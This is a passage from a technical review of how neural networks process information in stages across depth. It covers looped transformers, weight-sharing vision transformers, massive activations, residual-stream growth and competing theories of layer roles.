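Blayney and colleagues removed this pressure by training small models from scratch with the loss applied only after the last of four loops. The models had 4, 8 or 12 looped layers between two opening and two closing layers. They still developed a repeating mixing profile similar to that of an ordinary 12-layer model. The match was closest without input injection. With injection, the last loop resembled the ordinary model more closely and the earlier loops less so. The models used only 512-component vectors and 3.7 billion training tokens, so larger models might behave differently.

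A larger version of Ouro gives further evidence that the profile depends on the weights. Its developers duplicated the smaller model's 24 layers to make a 48-layer stack, then continued training. Each half of the stack separately resembles the full depth of Llama. If stages depended only on relative depth, training should have stretched one profile over all 48 layers. However, the continued training may have been too short to reorganise the layers.

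### Predictions inside a loop

The mixing score describes only attention, so Blayney and colleagues also studied what the vectors contain, using ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes on the averaged token vectors generally chose the right answer most often in the middle layers, while the accuracy of the logit lens rose towards the end of the stack. Both results agree with those from ordinary decoder-only models.

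In Ouro's later loops, logit-lens accuracy falls and then recovers. Each of these loops starts from vectors that the previous loop prepared for the output, and its early layers seem to convert them back into a form suited to further processing. The paper calls this repeated "detokenization", although the layers aren't joining word pieces. Retrofitted Llama, Parcae and Huginn can leave preparing vectors for the output to closing layers, which run only once.

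The entropy of the logit lens's predictions also follows the ordinary pattern within each loop, but it does not fall meaningfully from one loop to the next. If late sharpening depended on how many layers had already run, predictions should be sharper in the fourth loop than in the first. Sharpening therefore appears to depend on particular layers near the end of the stack.

Other measurements still depend on the loop number. In Huginn, probe accuracy rose strongly over about the first ten loops and then levelled off. During those first loops, the same four layers, with unchanged weights, kept adding useful information.

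### Huginn's normalisation

Huginn's mixing profile resembles that of no ordinary model in the comparison, and the entropy of its token vectors shows no recognisable stages either. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the way Huginn normalises the residual stream. With $n$ for a normalisation step, each of its layers computes

$$\hat{X} = n\big(X + \mathrm{Attn}(n(X))\big), \qquad X' = n\big(\hat{X} + \mathrm{MLP}(n(\hat{X}))\big)$$

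In Huginn, the next outer normalisation brings any unusually long vector back to normal length, so massive activations cannot build up. Retrofitted Llama and Parcae lack this normalisation, so massive activations can form and persist in their residual streams.

Ouro normalises the stream once after each full loop, which interrupts massive activations without preventing them. Its results fall in between, as its mixing profile partly matches Llama's, but the entropy of its token vectors does not and changes considerably from loop to loop. In retrofitted Llama and Parcae, entropy follows roughly the same pattern as in the ordinary models. This ordering supports the explanation, although the models also differ in size, data and number of looped layers.

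An intervention on retrofitted Llama gives more direct evidence. The MLP in the model's second layer creates the massive activations, and when that MLP's output was set to zero, the mixing profile no longer resembled the ordinary model's. Zeroing any early MLP might disturb later layers, so the experiment needs a comparison in which the zeroed MLP is one that does not create massive activations.

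Massive activations and attention sinks may also be less directly linked than this account assumes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that the two usually occur together because most models normalise the input to each component but not the stream. When they removed this arrangement, the two no longer occurred together. Huginn's unusual attention could therefore be a separate effect of its normalisation rather than a consequence of its lack of massive activations.

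Huginn's layers nevertheless have distinct roles. Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) gave the model 100 short arithmetic questions and ran 16 loops on each. When they decoded the vectors with the logit lens, the token that Huginn eventually output ranked high after most of the looped layers but dropped sharply after the fourth. The pattern reversed when they first passed the vectors through Huginn's closing layers. Nearly all of the fourth layer's top five tokens were then numbers or minus signs, compared with almost none under the logit lens.

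The fourth layer's output has to work as input to both the next loop and the closing layers, which may be why it takes a different form. Huginn therefore has its own regular cycle, which doesn't resemble an ordinary model's. The result also makes logit-lens curves for Huginn hard to interpret, because they depend on whether the closing layers are included.

Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that successive loops carry out successive steps of a calculation. If they do, then for 2 × 3 + 1 the intermediate result 6 should become prominent before the answer 7. In 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer rose in rank together in the early loops, and the final answer ranked higher from the start. More loops helped little on harder problems. Accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving,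 compared with 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

### Fixed points

A looped model reaches a fixed point when another pass through the looped layers, $S$, leaves its state $X$ unchanged, so that $S(X) = X$. Each layer then also has a fixed point, usually a different one, because its output is the same in every loop. For example, the remaining layers turn the first layer's output, $B_1(X)$, back into $X$, and the next loop produces $B_1(X)$ again, so the state follows a closed cycle.

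Blayney and colleagues approximated the fixed point with the state after 128 loops. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae approached it quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, describes some token states that orbit instead when the prompt requires numerical reasoning. Blayney and colleagues found such exceptions in only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% with the long system prompt used in that paper. Even on the prompt with the strongest orbit, the attention profile stayed very consistent.

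Convergence makes some of the repetition inevitable. If a layer with fixed weights receives nearly the same vectors in every loop, it will produce nearly the same attention pattern, whatever that pattern is. The repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that training favours a particular order of stages. The resemblance to ordinary models is stronger evidence, because convergence does not require it.

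Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, worked out when a loop should converge. They wrote each loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

The matrix $A$ determines how much of the previous state carries over, $B$ adds the input, and $R$ contains the attention and MLP computations. Without $R$, a deviation from the fixed point is multiplied by $A$ in every loop. The deviation is certain to shrink only if the spectral radius $\rho(A)$, the largest absolute value of $A$'s eigenvalues, is below 1.

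Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the input adds 1 in every loop. With $A = 0.5$, the state goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2. With $A = 1$, it goes to 1, 2 and 3 and grows without limit. In a real model, $R$ could still prevent convergence even when the radius is below 1.

The spectral radius of $A$ predicted training failures well. When Prairie and colleagues left $A$ unconstrained, the radius was at least 1 in the runs that diverged and below 1 in the runs that converged. Parcae, which keeps the radius below 1 by design, trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, while the unconstrained model succeeded only at the lowest. Blayney and colleagues measured a radius of 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, which has no such constraint. The analysis does not apply directly to Ouro or Huginn, because both normalise the residual stream.

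### Running more loops than in training

Blayney and colleagues used this condition to test whether stability keeps the stages in place. They took the 140-million-parameter version of Parcae and replaced $A$ with a single number $\rho$, which they set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. The number of loops varied during training, averaging 8 and never exceeding 16. They then ran the trained models for up to 128 loops.

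With $\rho = 1$, the residual stream kept growing, and perplexity rose once the model ran more loops than it had in training. The model's mixing profile also drifted far from the one at loop 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, perplexity stayed consistent and the profile remained close to its trained form. The models share a design and training recipe, so this is good evidence that stability helps preserve the stages. However, the growing stream could cause both the change in stages and the worse predictions, so the comparison does not show that the first causes the second.

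The large models behave similarly. Retrofitted Llama, which has a fixed point, kept its profile far beyond the number of loops it was trained with, while Ouro's drifted. Extra loops also make Ouro's answers worse, according to earlier work that Blayney and colleagues cite, but leave Huginn's performance unchanged or slightly better.

Convergence also limits how much repeated layers can change the state. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model with three separate loops: layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within each loop, changes to the state became small after 5–10 repetitions. The change from one loop to the next was much larger than the average change per repetition within a loop, which suggests that new weights change the state more than further repetition does. However, the model receives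 random noise whenever it enters a new loop, which may enlarge the change between loops.

In later checkpoints, the cosine similarity between consecutive steps was 0.5–0.65, an angle of roughly 50–60 degrees. The steps therefore still point in broadly similar directions, although Pappone and colleagues describe them as increasingly orthogonal.

### The same weights doing different work

Loops with the same attention profile may not all perform the same operation. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* by having a small looped model follow arrows from node to node in a graph. The model learned to take eight steps in eight loops, but the training signal covered only the final node. In some cases the decoded position advanced mostly one node per loop, and in others mostly two.

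The researchers then froze a model that had learned to take the eight steps in six loops, and trained a linear map to adjust its state before one additional loop. One version of the map made that loop advance by one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another version made it advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The map treats each token separately and so cannot follow the graph itself, which means the shared layers must have carried out both the one-node and two-node advances.

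Attention accounts for much of the difference. When Wu and colleagues copied only the attention patterns from runs with the one-step map into runs without it, average accuracy in three models rose from 39.2% to 61.6%. In the larger Ouro model, which they had fine-tuned on a task about passing a letter between people, copying the patterns of 16 attention heads raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 248 out of 256. The effect of shared weights therefore depends on the state that enters them, at least in tasks built around repeated steps.

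Two looped models can also divide the same task differently. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied chains of relations between entities, such as from a person to an employer to a city. One model kept the current entity at the position where it would give its answer and fetched one new relation per loop. The other passed intermediate entities along the input from one relation to the next. The models differed in input injection, normalisation and training schedule, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. In both models, successive loops advanced the task, but the average mixing score would not reveal this progress over depth.

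Repeating layers can also widen the context they draw on. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built looped models whose attention reaches only the last $w$ tokens. After $T$ loops, information can travel about $Tw$ tokens, because each token attends to nearby tokens that have already gathered information from further back. Looped models can therefore shift from local to wider context, as ordinary models do across their early layers, without separate weights for each distance.

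Training examples also affect the loops unequally. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) divided each example's estimated influence on a prediction among the loops. In a looped language model with 330 million parameters, the influence grew geometrically from loop to loop. They suggest that the model tracks how far it has progressed, but unequal influence alone does not show which computation each loop performs.

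Looped language models benefit from some difference between loops. In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) gave each loop small adjustments to the shared weights. The gain was marginal with two loops but clear with four or eight. In a 300-million-parameter model, the adjustments added only 1.1–4.3% to the parameters outside the embeddings. A model with twice as many separate layers still predicted text better for about the same training computation, but it had 51.4% more parameters. Small loop-specific adjustments therefore recover some, but not all, of the performance lost by sharing weights exactly.

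### Replacing a vision transformer's layers with a few blocks

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead start with ordinary trained vision transformers and ask how many different layers they need. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, they propose that the layers form a few contiguous phases, and that one repeated block can replace all the layers in a phase. They call this the block-recurrent hypothesis. For it to hold, the replacement must reproduce the vectors at every layer, not only the final output, and use the same amount of computation.

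To find the phases, they compared the vectors at every pair of layers and placed the borders so that similarity was high within each phase and low between phases. They then trained a replacement called Raptor, with one block per phase, to imitate the original model's vectors layer by layer. Raptor recovered 96% of DINOv2's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet with two blocks and 98% with three.

A recurrent copy does not prove that the original layers all do the same work, because a shared block can change its behaviour with its input. Jacobs and colleagues tested the original layers more directly by replacing individual layers of a 12-layer DINOv2 model with other layers from the same model. Accuracy survived when the substitute came from the same phase but collapsed when it came from a different one. This is evidence that the borders between groups of layers are real. In Llama 2, by contrast,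 filling the middle of the network with copies of its centre layer reduced performance to guessing, but that change was more drastic than replacing a single layer.

Training affects how well such sharing works. When the researchers randomly skipped more layers while training small vision transformers, the layers' vectors became more alike and Raptor imitated them better. Random skipping means that a layer's input can come from different earlier layers, which favours vectors in a form that neighbouring layers can also use. The similarity between layers, and the boundaries drawn from it, may therefore partly reflect this training technique, which many vision models use.

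### One block at every depth

Other researchers trained models with a single block from the start. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, compared ordinary vision transformers with bViT, which runs one block 12 or 24 times. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, developed reViT, which uses the same attention weights at every depth but varies the MLP. They compared it with an ordinary model, DeiT III, and with a four-block Raptor trained from scratch. The table gives ImageNet accuracy. Because the two studies used different training recipes, the fair comparison is between each shared model and the ordinary model from its own study.

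| Size | Ordinary model (bViT study) | bViT: one block | Ordinary model (reViT study) | Raptor: four blocks | reViT: one block with a varying MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 68.1% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 78.2% |
| Base | 78.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| Large | 80.8% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |

At the two larger sizes, bViT comes within about one percentage point of the ordinary model. The large version has 14.6 million parameters instead of 304.3 million. At these widths, image classification gains little from having different weights in every layer. The small model loses ten points. Running the block more times or adding attention heads did not close the gap, but using wider vectors helped substantially. Wider vectors may have more room to record how far the processing has progressed, but Byra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

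The single block still produces something like stages. In the base model, attention from the classification token focused best on the pictured object around the middle of the 12 steps and then became less precise. Accuracy was low when the model stopped before about the sixth step, then rose sharply with later stopping points. The low early accuracy may be partly because the classifier was trained only on the final state, but this would not explain why the attention changed. Images designed to activate the same MLP neuron also changed, from simple textures at early steps to more structured patterns at later ones.

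Vision models therefore don't need separate weights for each layer to process in stages. The middle layers of ProtAlBERT, a protein model whose layers share weights, do best on several tasks, which suggests the same for protein models. In language, most looped models repeat their stages in every loop, which suggests that the stages depend more on the weights. One likely reason is that their loops usually contain several different layers, which can learn different roles during training. bViT repeats only one layer, so any division into stages has to come from changes in the state.

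ReViT helps to show what distinct weights add. It stores several complete MLPs and blends their weights at each step into one. If the MLPs have weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_E$, step $t$ of $L$ uses

$$\theta(t) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_e(s_t)\,\theta_e, \qquad s_t = \frac{t}{L-1}$$

Steps are counted from zero, so $s_t$ runs from 0 to 1. The shares $g_e$ add up to 1 and depend only on depth, so every image goes through the same MLP at a given step.

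The small version of reViT reached 70.6% with one MLP and 78.2% with four. Using four also adds stored parameters, but they would be equivalent to one MLP if the blend were the same at every step. The 7.6-point gain therefore comes mainly from letting the weights vary with depth. Small models apparently need this variation, while wide ones work largely without it.

Two methods that don't receive the depth explicitly did almost as well as reViT in the same test. They choose the blend from the current image representation, and reached 77.7% and 77.9%. That representation changes from step to step, so it may contain enough information about the current depth for the network to select suitable weights.

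How much performance a model loses by sharing layers also depends on the task. Bulat and colleagues trained reViT to imitate the final output of DINOv2. On ImageNet classification, a linear probe scored 79.4% with one MLP and 83.9% with eight, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2. On a segmentation test, which requires a label for every part of the image, reViT scored 39.7 out of 100 with one MLP and 45.8 with eight, compared with 47.5 for DINOv2. Even with eight MLPs, reViT lost proportionally more on segmentation than on classification, so classification accuracy alone can understate how much a model gains from distinct layers.

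## Theories of why stages would arise

Researchers have proposed several theories of why a trained network would do different kinds of processing at different depths. The theories start from different assumptions, so they make different predictions for encoders, state-space models, image networks and protein models. Each accounts for only some of the stages.

### Constraints at the input and output

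At the input, each token's vector depends on that token alone, so the first layers have to gather context before the network can do much else. At the output, a single matrix has to produce the answer from the final vector. Neither constraint applies directly to the layers in between. If a network applied any invertible map to a middle layer's vectors and undid it before the next layer, the output would be the same, so the training loss does not determine what form the information takes there.

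Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a version of this idea to explain why compression occurs at mid-depth. They suggest that middle layers can develop extreme values because they don't have to gather context, as early layers do, or prepare the next token, as late layers do. They do not test this hypothesis separately.

The theory makes a clear prediction about late layers, which should depend on what the model has to output.

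| Model | Required output | Prediction for the last layers | Result in the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token language model | The following token | Move from the current token to the next | Found |
| Masked text or speech model | A hidden part of the input | Return towards the input | Found |
| Supervised vision transformer | A class label | Bring out the class, with no return to the patches | Class information rises to the end |
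| Encoder with a separate decoder | Vectors for the decoder | No preparation of a final answer | Found in a translation model |

The best evidence comes from fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0. Once the model had learned to transcribe speech, the representations in its last layers no longer moved back towards the input.

Measurements on decoder-only models also fit the theory. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that probes were most accurate on multiple-choice questions at 25–75% of depth. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed nearly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. Probes could therefore read the answer before it was in the form the output matrix requires.

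The evidence about the input is weaker. Words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild, which fits the theory, but there seems to be no experiment that varies the input and output units separately. Researchers could train the same network on the same word pieces with two different targets, such as the next word piece and the next character. If the theory is right, the early layers should stay similar while the late layers diverge.

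The theory explains why the ends of a network have special roles, but not what happens between them. It leaves the middle layers free to compress their vectors or spread them out, so it predicts neither an entropy valley nor a peak in intrinsic dimension. It also doesn't easily account for small looped models that repeat their attention profile in every loop, even when training applies the loss only after the last loop.

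### Layers as small steps that reduce the loss

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive layers refine the same estimate instead of each building a new representation. They studied ResNets, convolutional image networks with residual connections. A ResNet's blocks form groups, and the size of the representation changes only between groups. In this account, the first block in a group makes a rough estimate and the others improve it.

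Let $a^k$ be the value of a feature after block $k$, and $A$ the value it is approaching. If every estimate is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a^k - A] = 0 \quad \text{for every } k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[a^k - a^{k-1}] = \mathbb{E}[F_k] = 0$$

The update $F_k$ that each block adds must therefore average zero over the data. In a 50-layer ResNet, Greff and colleagues found that the average error was close to zero in three of the four groups and that the errors became less spread out from block to block. This decrease in spread is weak evidence because nobody knows the true value of $A$. If the group's last output is used as an estimate of $A$, the error must reach zero at the end whatever the blocks do.

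Layer-removal experiments by Veit and colleagues, cited by Greff and colleagues, give stronger support. Removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, raised its error to about 90% on a ten-class test, which is no better than guessing. Removing a single block from a ResNet usually did little harm. The ResNets were also much deeper, so each block was a smaller part of the network, but the contrast suggests that residual connections are important for tolerating a missing layer.

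Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, related these small updates to the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. If layer $j$ adds a small update $F_j(h_j)$ to its input $h_j$, a first-order approximation gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial h_j$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss, so it favours updates whose dot product with the gradient is negative. Each layer then takes a small step that reduces the loss. The argument does not depend on text, attention or next-token prediction, so it should apply to any residual network with small updates.

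In ResNets trained on small photographs, the cosine between a block's update and the gradient of the loss was negative throughout, and more strongly so in the later blocks. At the last block of a 110-layer model it was about −0.1, an angle of 96 degrees, so most of that block's update was perpendicular to the gradient and had no first-order effect on the loss.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also applied the final classifier to each of the last five blocks and found that the entropy of its predictions fell across these blocks. This is direct evidence of late sharpening in an image network without attention. However, the loss on test images rose after the last block, so the sharper predictions were not necessarily better.

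The first blocks behaved differently. In two designs, the first block changed the representation by up to twice its original length, and removing that block was catastrophic. In the other two, extra layers between the groups made much of this change. A transformer has the same width throughout and usually lacks these extra layers, so it most resembles a ResNet that relies heavily on its first block. This supports the idea that a language model's first layer converts the input into a form the later layers can use.

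If layers refine one estimate, their updates should also tend to agree in direction. Hoang and colleagues provide a reference point for checking this with their variation ratio, which is zero when every layer adds the same update. For independent random steps of equal average size, they calculate that the ratio for $L$ layers should be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{6(L+1)}{\pi L(L+2)}}$$

| Layers | Minimum for random steps | Transformers | State-space models | Hybrids |
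|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.277 | 0.289–0.324 | 0.244–0.263 | 0.180–0.194 |
| 32 | 0.241 | 0.194–0.263 | – | – |
| 48 | 0.197 | – | 0.162–0.172 | – |
| 64 | 0.171 | 0.205 | 0.133–0.148 | 0.140 |

All the state-space models in the table are steadier than random steps would be, which fits gradual refinement. The transformers are less consistent, and values slightly above the minimum are inconclusive. Real updates also vary in size across layers, and the ratio does not measure whether they reduce the loss.

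Iterative refinement explains why models still work with some layers missing and, where the output is a probability distribution, why late layers sharpen it. It does not explain detokenization, the abstraction peak, or why replacing Llama 2's middle layers with copies of one layer reduces performance to guessing. If the layers all refined the same estimate, they should be more interchangeable.

Even late blocks in ResNets are not fully interchangeable. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made them share weights, the representations grew out of control and performance fell. Giving each repetition its own normalisation reduced the test error to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for a shallower network with about as many parameters. The unshared network had three times as many parameters and an error of 6.13%.

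### One token with a very long vector

The theory of massive activations explains the entropy valley mathematically. Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, and let the rows of $Z$ be their vectors. One vector, $x_0$, has length $M$, and the others have length 1. The eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between these vectors add up to the sum of their squared lengths, $M^2 + T - 1$. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the maximum of $\lVert Zv \rVert^2$ over all vectors $v$ of length 1.

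Pointing $v$ in the direction of the long vector gives a lower bound:

$$\lambda_1 \ge M^2 + \sum_{i \ne 0} \cos^2\theta_i \ge M^2, \qquad \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \ge \frac{M^2}{M^2 + T - 1}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the long vector. With $M = 100$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the bound is $10{,}000 / 10{,}999$, or about 0.91.

With $M = 10$, the bound is only 0.09. The bound guarantees that the long vector contributes at least half of the total only when the vector's length is at least about the square root of the number of tokens. For a vector of fixed length, the valley should therefore become shallower as the text gets longer, which researchers could test without training a new model.

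Compression can also occur when all the token vectors point in similar directions, as they probably do in the first half of the diffusion model LLaDA. The cosine terms account for this case.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a three-stage account around this mechanism, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine:

- **Mixing, up to about 20% of depth.** Attention spreads broadly over the text. In some models this stage lasts only one layer.
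- **Compression, from about 20% to 85%.** The first token's vector becomes very long, and many attention heads attend mainly to that token. Because they copy almost nothing from it, little information moves between tokens.
- **Refinement, over the last 15%.** The other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than ten times as long. Entropy recovers, and attention often focuses on the current token or the one before it.

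Compression starts at a fixed layer in each model. In Pythia-410M, it starts at layer 5 whatever the text. Massive activations, low entropy and attention to the first token also appear together during Pythia's training, at around step 1,000. The same pattern holds for code, web text and mathematics, and in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, although the evidence for the largest models comes from only one prompt.

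Blocking the massive activation in Llama 3 8B kept entropy from collapsing and cut the share of heads attending mainly to the first token from at least 85% to zero. In some other models, heads kept attending to the first token even after the compression disappeared, so the massive activation is not always necessary for that attention pattern.

The same imbalance arises differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token's vector is long from the start and the other vectors shrink. Whether attention is focused in the last stage also depends on the architecture, since models without rotary position encoding return to broader mixing near the output.

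The inequality holds for any network, but it cannot be used to predict whether a network will develop a massive activation. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence from outside text. It reports that massive activations and compression appear together at layer 11 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences. The paper recommends taking features from layer 10, just before compression sets in. It bases this partly on research with other models and on numerical precision, so the recommendation does not establish which layer is best.

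Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, by contrast, argue that compression makes middle layers good for embeddings. In their tests of decoder-only models, embeddings were best at 25–75% of depth, where compression is strongest. But the inequality does not support this causal claim. BERT has good middle-layer embeddings without an entropy valley, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* finds no consistent compression in looped models, even though probes of these models also generally do best near the middle.

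Massive activations therefore explain the entropy valley and may explain why mixing stops, but not how a model joins word pieces, what the middle layers represent or why predictions sharpen. The peak in intrinsic dimension also needs another explanation, since researchers usually measure it across texts using one vector per text.

### Growth of the residual stream

Most current language models use pre-layer normalisation (pre-norm), which normalises the residual stream only at the input to each component. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this makes the stream grow in magnitude, which makes deep layers ineffective.

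For a component $f$ with normalisation $\mathrm{LN}$, the output and its derivative are

$$y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\, \mathrm{LN}(x)} \, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

Normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the last factor shrinks as $1/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is large, the derivative is close to the identity matrix $I$, and small changes in the input pass through the layer almost unchanged.

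The growth can also reinforce itself. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a later layer can overwrite what is already in the stream only if its update is about as long as the stream. Layers may therefore learn to write larger updates, which makes the stream grow further.

Sun and colleagues derive the growth of the variance under the assumption that inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed:

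$$\sigma_\ell^2 = \sigma_1^2 \, \Theta\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell-1} \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\Big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". The paper's abstract describes this growth as exponential, but exponential growth is only an upper bound. Starting from a variance of 1 and multiplying by one factor at a time gives 2, 3.4, 5.3 and 7.6, and the variance eventually grows in proportion to $\ell^2$.

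Sun and colleagues use exponential growth to show that the combined effect of all layers stays below a fixed limit. With quadratic growth, their bound keeps rising with depth, but the weaker conclusion still follows because each layer's departure from the identity shrinks roughly as $1/\ell$.

One experiment tested the role of normalisation by training two 130-million-parameter language models that differed only in where they normalised. One used pre-norm, and the other used post-norm, which normalises the residual stream after each update. In the pre-norm model, the deep layers resembled one another, and removing most layers after the first had little effect. In the post-norm model, the early layers resembled one another and could be removed with little effect.

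*Mix-LN* (2024) had reported the same reversal and found a matching difference in gradients at the start of training. They were larger in the deep layers under post-norm and in the early layers under pre-norm. Layers with very small gradients may learn less.

These results make it harder to compare encoders with decoders. BERT uses post-norm, and Sun and colleagues found that BERT-Large depends more on its deep layers than on its early ones. The matched pair shows the same pattern with next-token training, so BERT's profile may be due as much to normalisation as to the masked objective.

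Post-norm may also explain why BERT has no entropy valley. It repeatedly rescales token vectors to a similar length, which should prevent any one vector from growing much longer than the rest. Measuring prompt entropy in the two matched models would test this directly.

Variance growth also occurs in vision. In a small vision transformer trained without its usual scaling of updates, the variance of the deep layers exceeded 3,000. Multiplying the layers' updates by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ kept it below 150 but raised ImageNet accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.8%.

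In language models, Sun and colleagues apply the same factor to the normalised input of each component, a method called LayerNorm Scaling. It lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.7 in a one-billion-parameter model. In the 130-million-parameter model, the final variance fell from about 175 to 25, and removing deep layers did more harm than without the scaling.

Later work casts doubt on this as a general remedy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling moved computation to earlier layers instead of making later ones more useful. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling became worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method and depth did not remove the difference. If variance growth were the main obstacle, controlling it should help most in the deepest models.

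Causes other than normalisation and variance growth must also affect where redundancy appears. The matched diffusion and autoregressive models share an architecture, so normalisation cannot explain why their redundant layers lie at different depths. Variance growth accounts for weak late layers in many networks, but not for the additional weak early layers in masked and diffusion protein models. It also does not explain detokenization, abstraction, sharpening or the importance of the last layer in some models.

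### Attention, recurrence and hybrids

Hoang and colleagues analyse three mathematical cases of how different ways of combining tokens can affect representations. Each case depends on specific conditions.

The first concerns how much information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones. A head in Mamba-2 updates its state $S_t$ as follows:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t x_t^\top$$

The number $a_t$ controls how much of the old state remains, $\Delta_t$ scales the new input $x_t$, and $b_t$ determines where in the state the head writes it. Later tokens receive information from earlier ones only through the state, so if the state has $N$ coordinates per feature, the matrix of weights from earlier to later tokens has rank at most $N$.

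With $N = 2$, for example, a state-space head cannot let three later tokens each retrieve a different earlier token independently, because that pattern has rank 3. An attention head can come arbitrarily close to this pattern for any number of tokens. This difference could help explain why probes recover an answer's location less well from state-space models when the answer is in the middle of a long input.

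The limit is much looser for a whole layer. In the hybrid Mamba-2 model, a recurrent layer has 80 heads, each with a state of 128 by 64 values, for a total of 655,360 values. The rank limit also relies on the weights being fixed, but in practice they depend on the input.

In the second case, repeated Mamba-2 updates can make tokens more alike while the updates themselves change very little from one layer to the next. Hoang and colleagues take two tokens that share one component and differ in another, and construct a block that removes a small part of the difference each time it is applied. If every layer removes 0.1% of the remaining difference, about 22% of the starting difference is left after 1,500 layers, yet successive updates differ by at most a millionth of the starting difference.

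This construction shows that steady updates and loss of diversity can occur together, but not that Mamba-2 tends towards either. It reuses one block with specially chosen weights, and reversing the sign of the block's output would make the tokens move apart. An ordinary MLP could also remove the difference between tokens, since the effect does not require recurrence. The construction therefore does not explain why training leads many state-space models to lose diversity in their late layers.

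The third case concerns hybrids, in which recurrent layers follow an attention layer. Suppose the attention layer changes the stream by $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and the change is $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ after the recurrent layers. If layer $l$'s update changes by at most $s_l$ times any change in its input, with $s_l$ below 1, then

$$\prod_l (1 - s_l) \le \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{in}} \rVert} \le \prod_l (1 + s_l)$$

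The hybrid Mamba-2 model has seven recurrent layers after its last attention layer. If $s_l$ were 0.1 in each, between 48% and 195% of the original change would remain. If $s_l$ were 0.5, the guaranteed minimum would be less than 1%. So information from attention can survive while token diversity falls, which fits the hybrid's accurate probes and low effective rank. But the bound limits only the size of the change, and a probe's accuracy also depends on whether the direction of the change distinguishes the possible answers.

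Together, these cases help explain why memory and token diversity differ between architectures. None of them explains why stages would occur in a particular order, or why detokenization, an abstraction peak or late sharpening would occur.

### Separating theories with the same predictions

Iterative refinement and variance growth both predict that late layers will change the stream only slightly. The original experiments on refinement cannot distinguish between the two, because those ResNets also normalised the input to each block but left the stream unnormalised. The late updates may have been relatively small because the stream had grown, rather than because the network was making fine adjustments.

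Other theories overlap in similar ways:

| Shared prediction | Competing theories | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Late layers make small relative changes | Iterative refinement; variance growth | Size of each update and its cosine with the loss gradient, in matched pre-norm and post-norm models |
| Predictions sharpen near the output | Output constraints; iterative refinement | Prediction entropy at each layer, with the loss applied only at the end or at several depths |
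| Token vectors have low entropy | Massive activations; a direction shared by all tokens | Entropy with and without the longest token |
| Middle layers give the best embeddings | Freedom from input and output constraints; compression | Embedding quality after blocking massive activations |

The matched pre-norm and post-norm models would be especially useful for comparing late layers. If variance growth makes late updates small, they should be larger relative to the stream in the post-norm model than in the pre-norm model. If the refinement theory is right, late updates should still point against the loss gradient in both models. Both theories could be right, with normalisation determining the size of the updates and training determining their direction.
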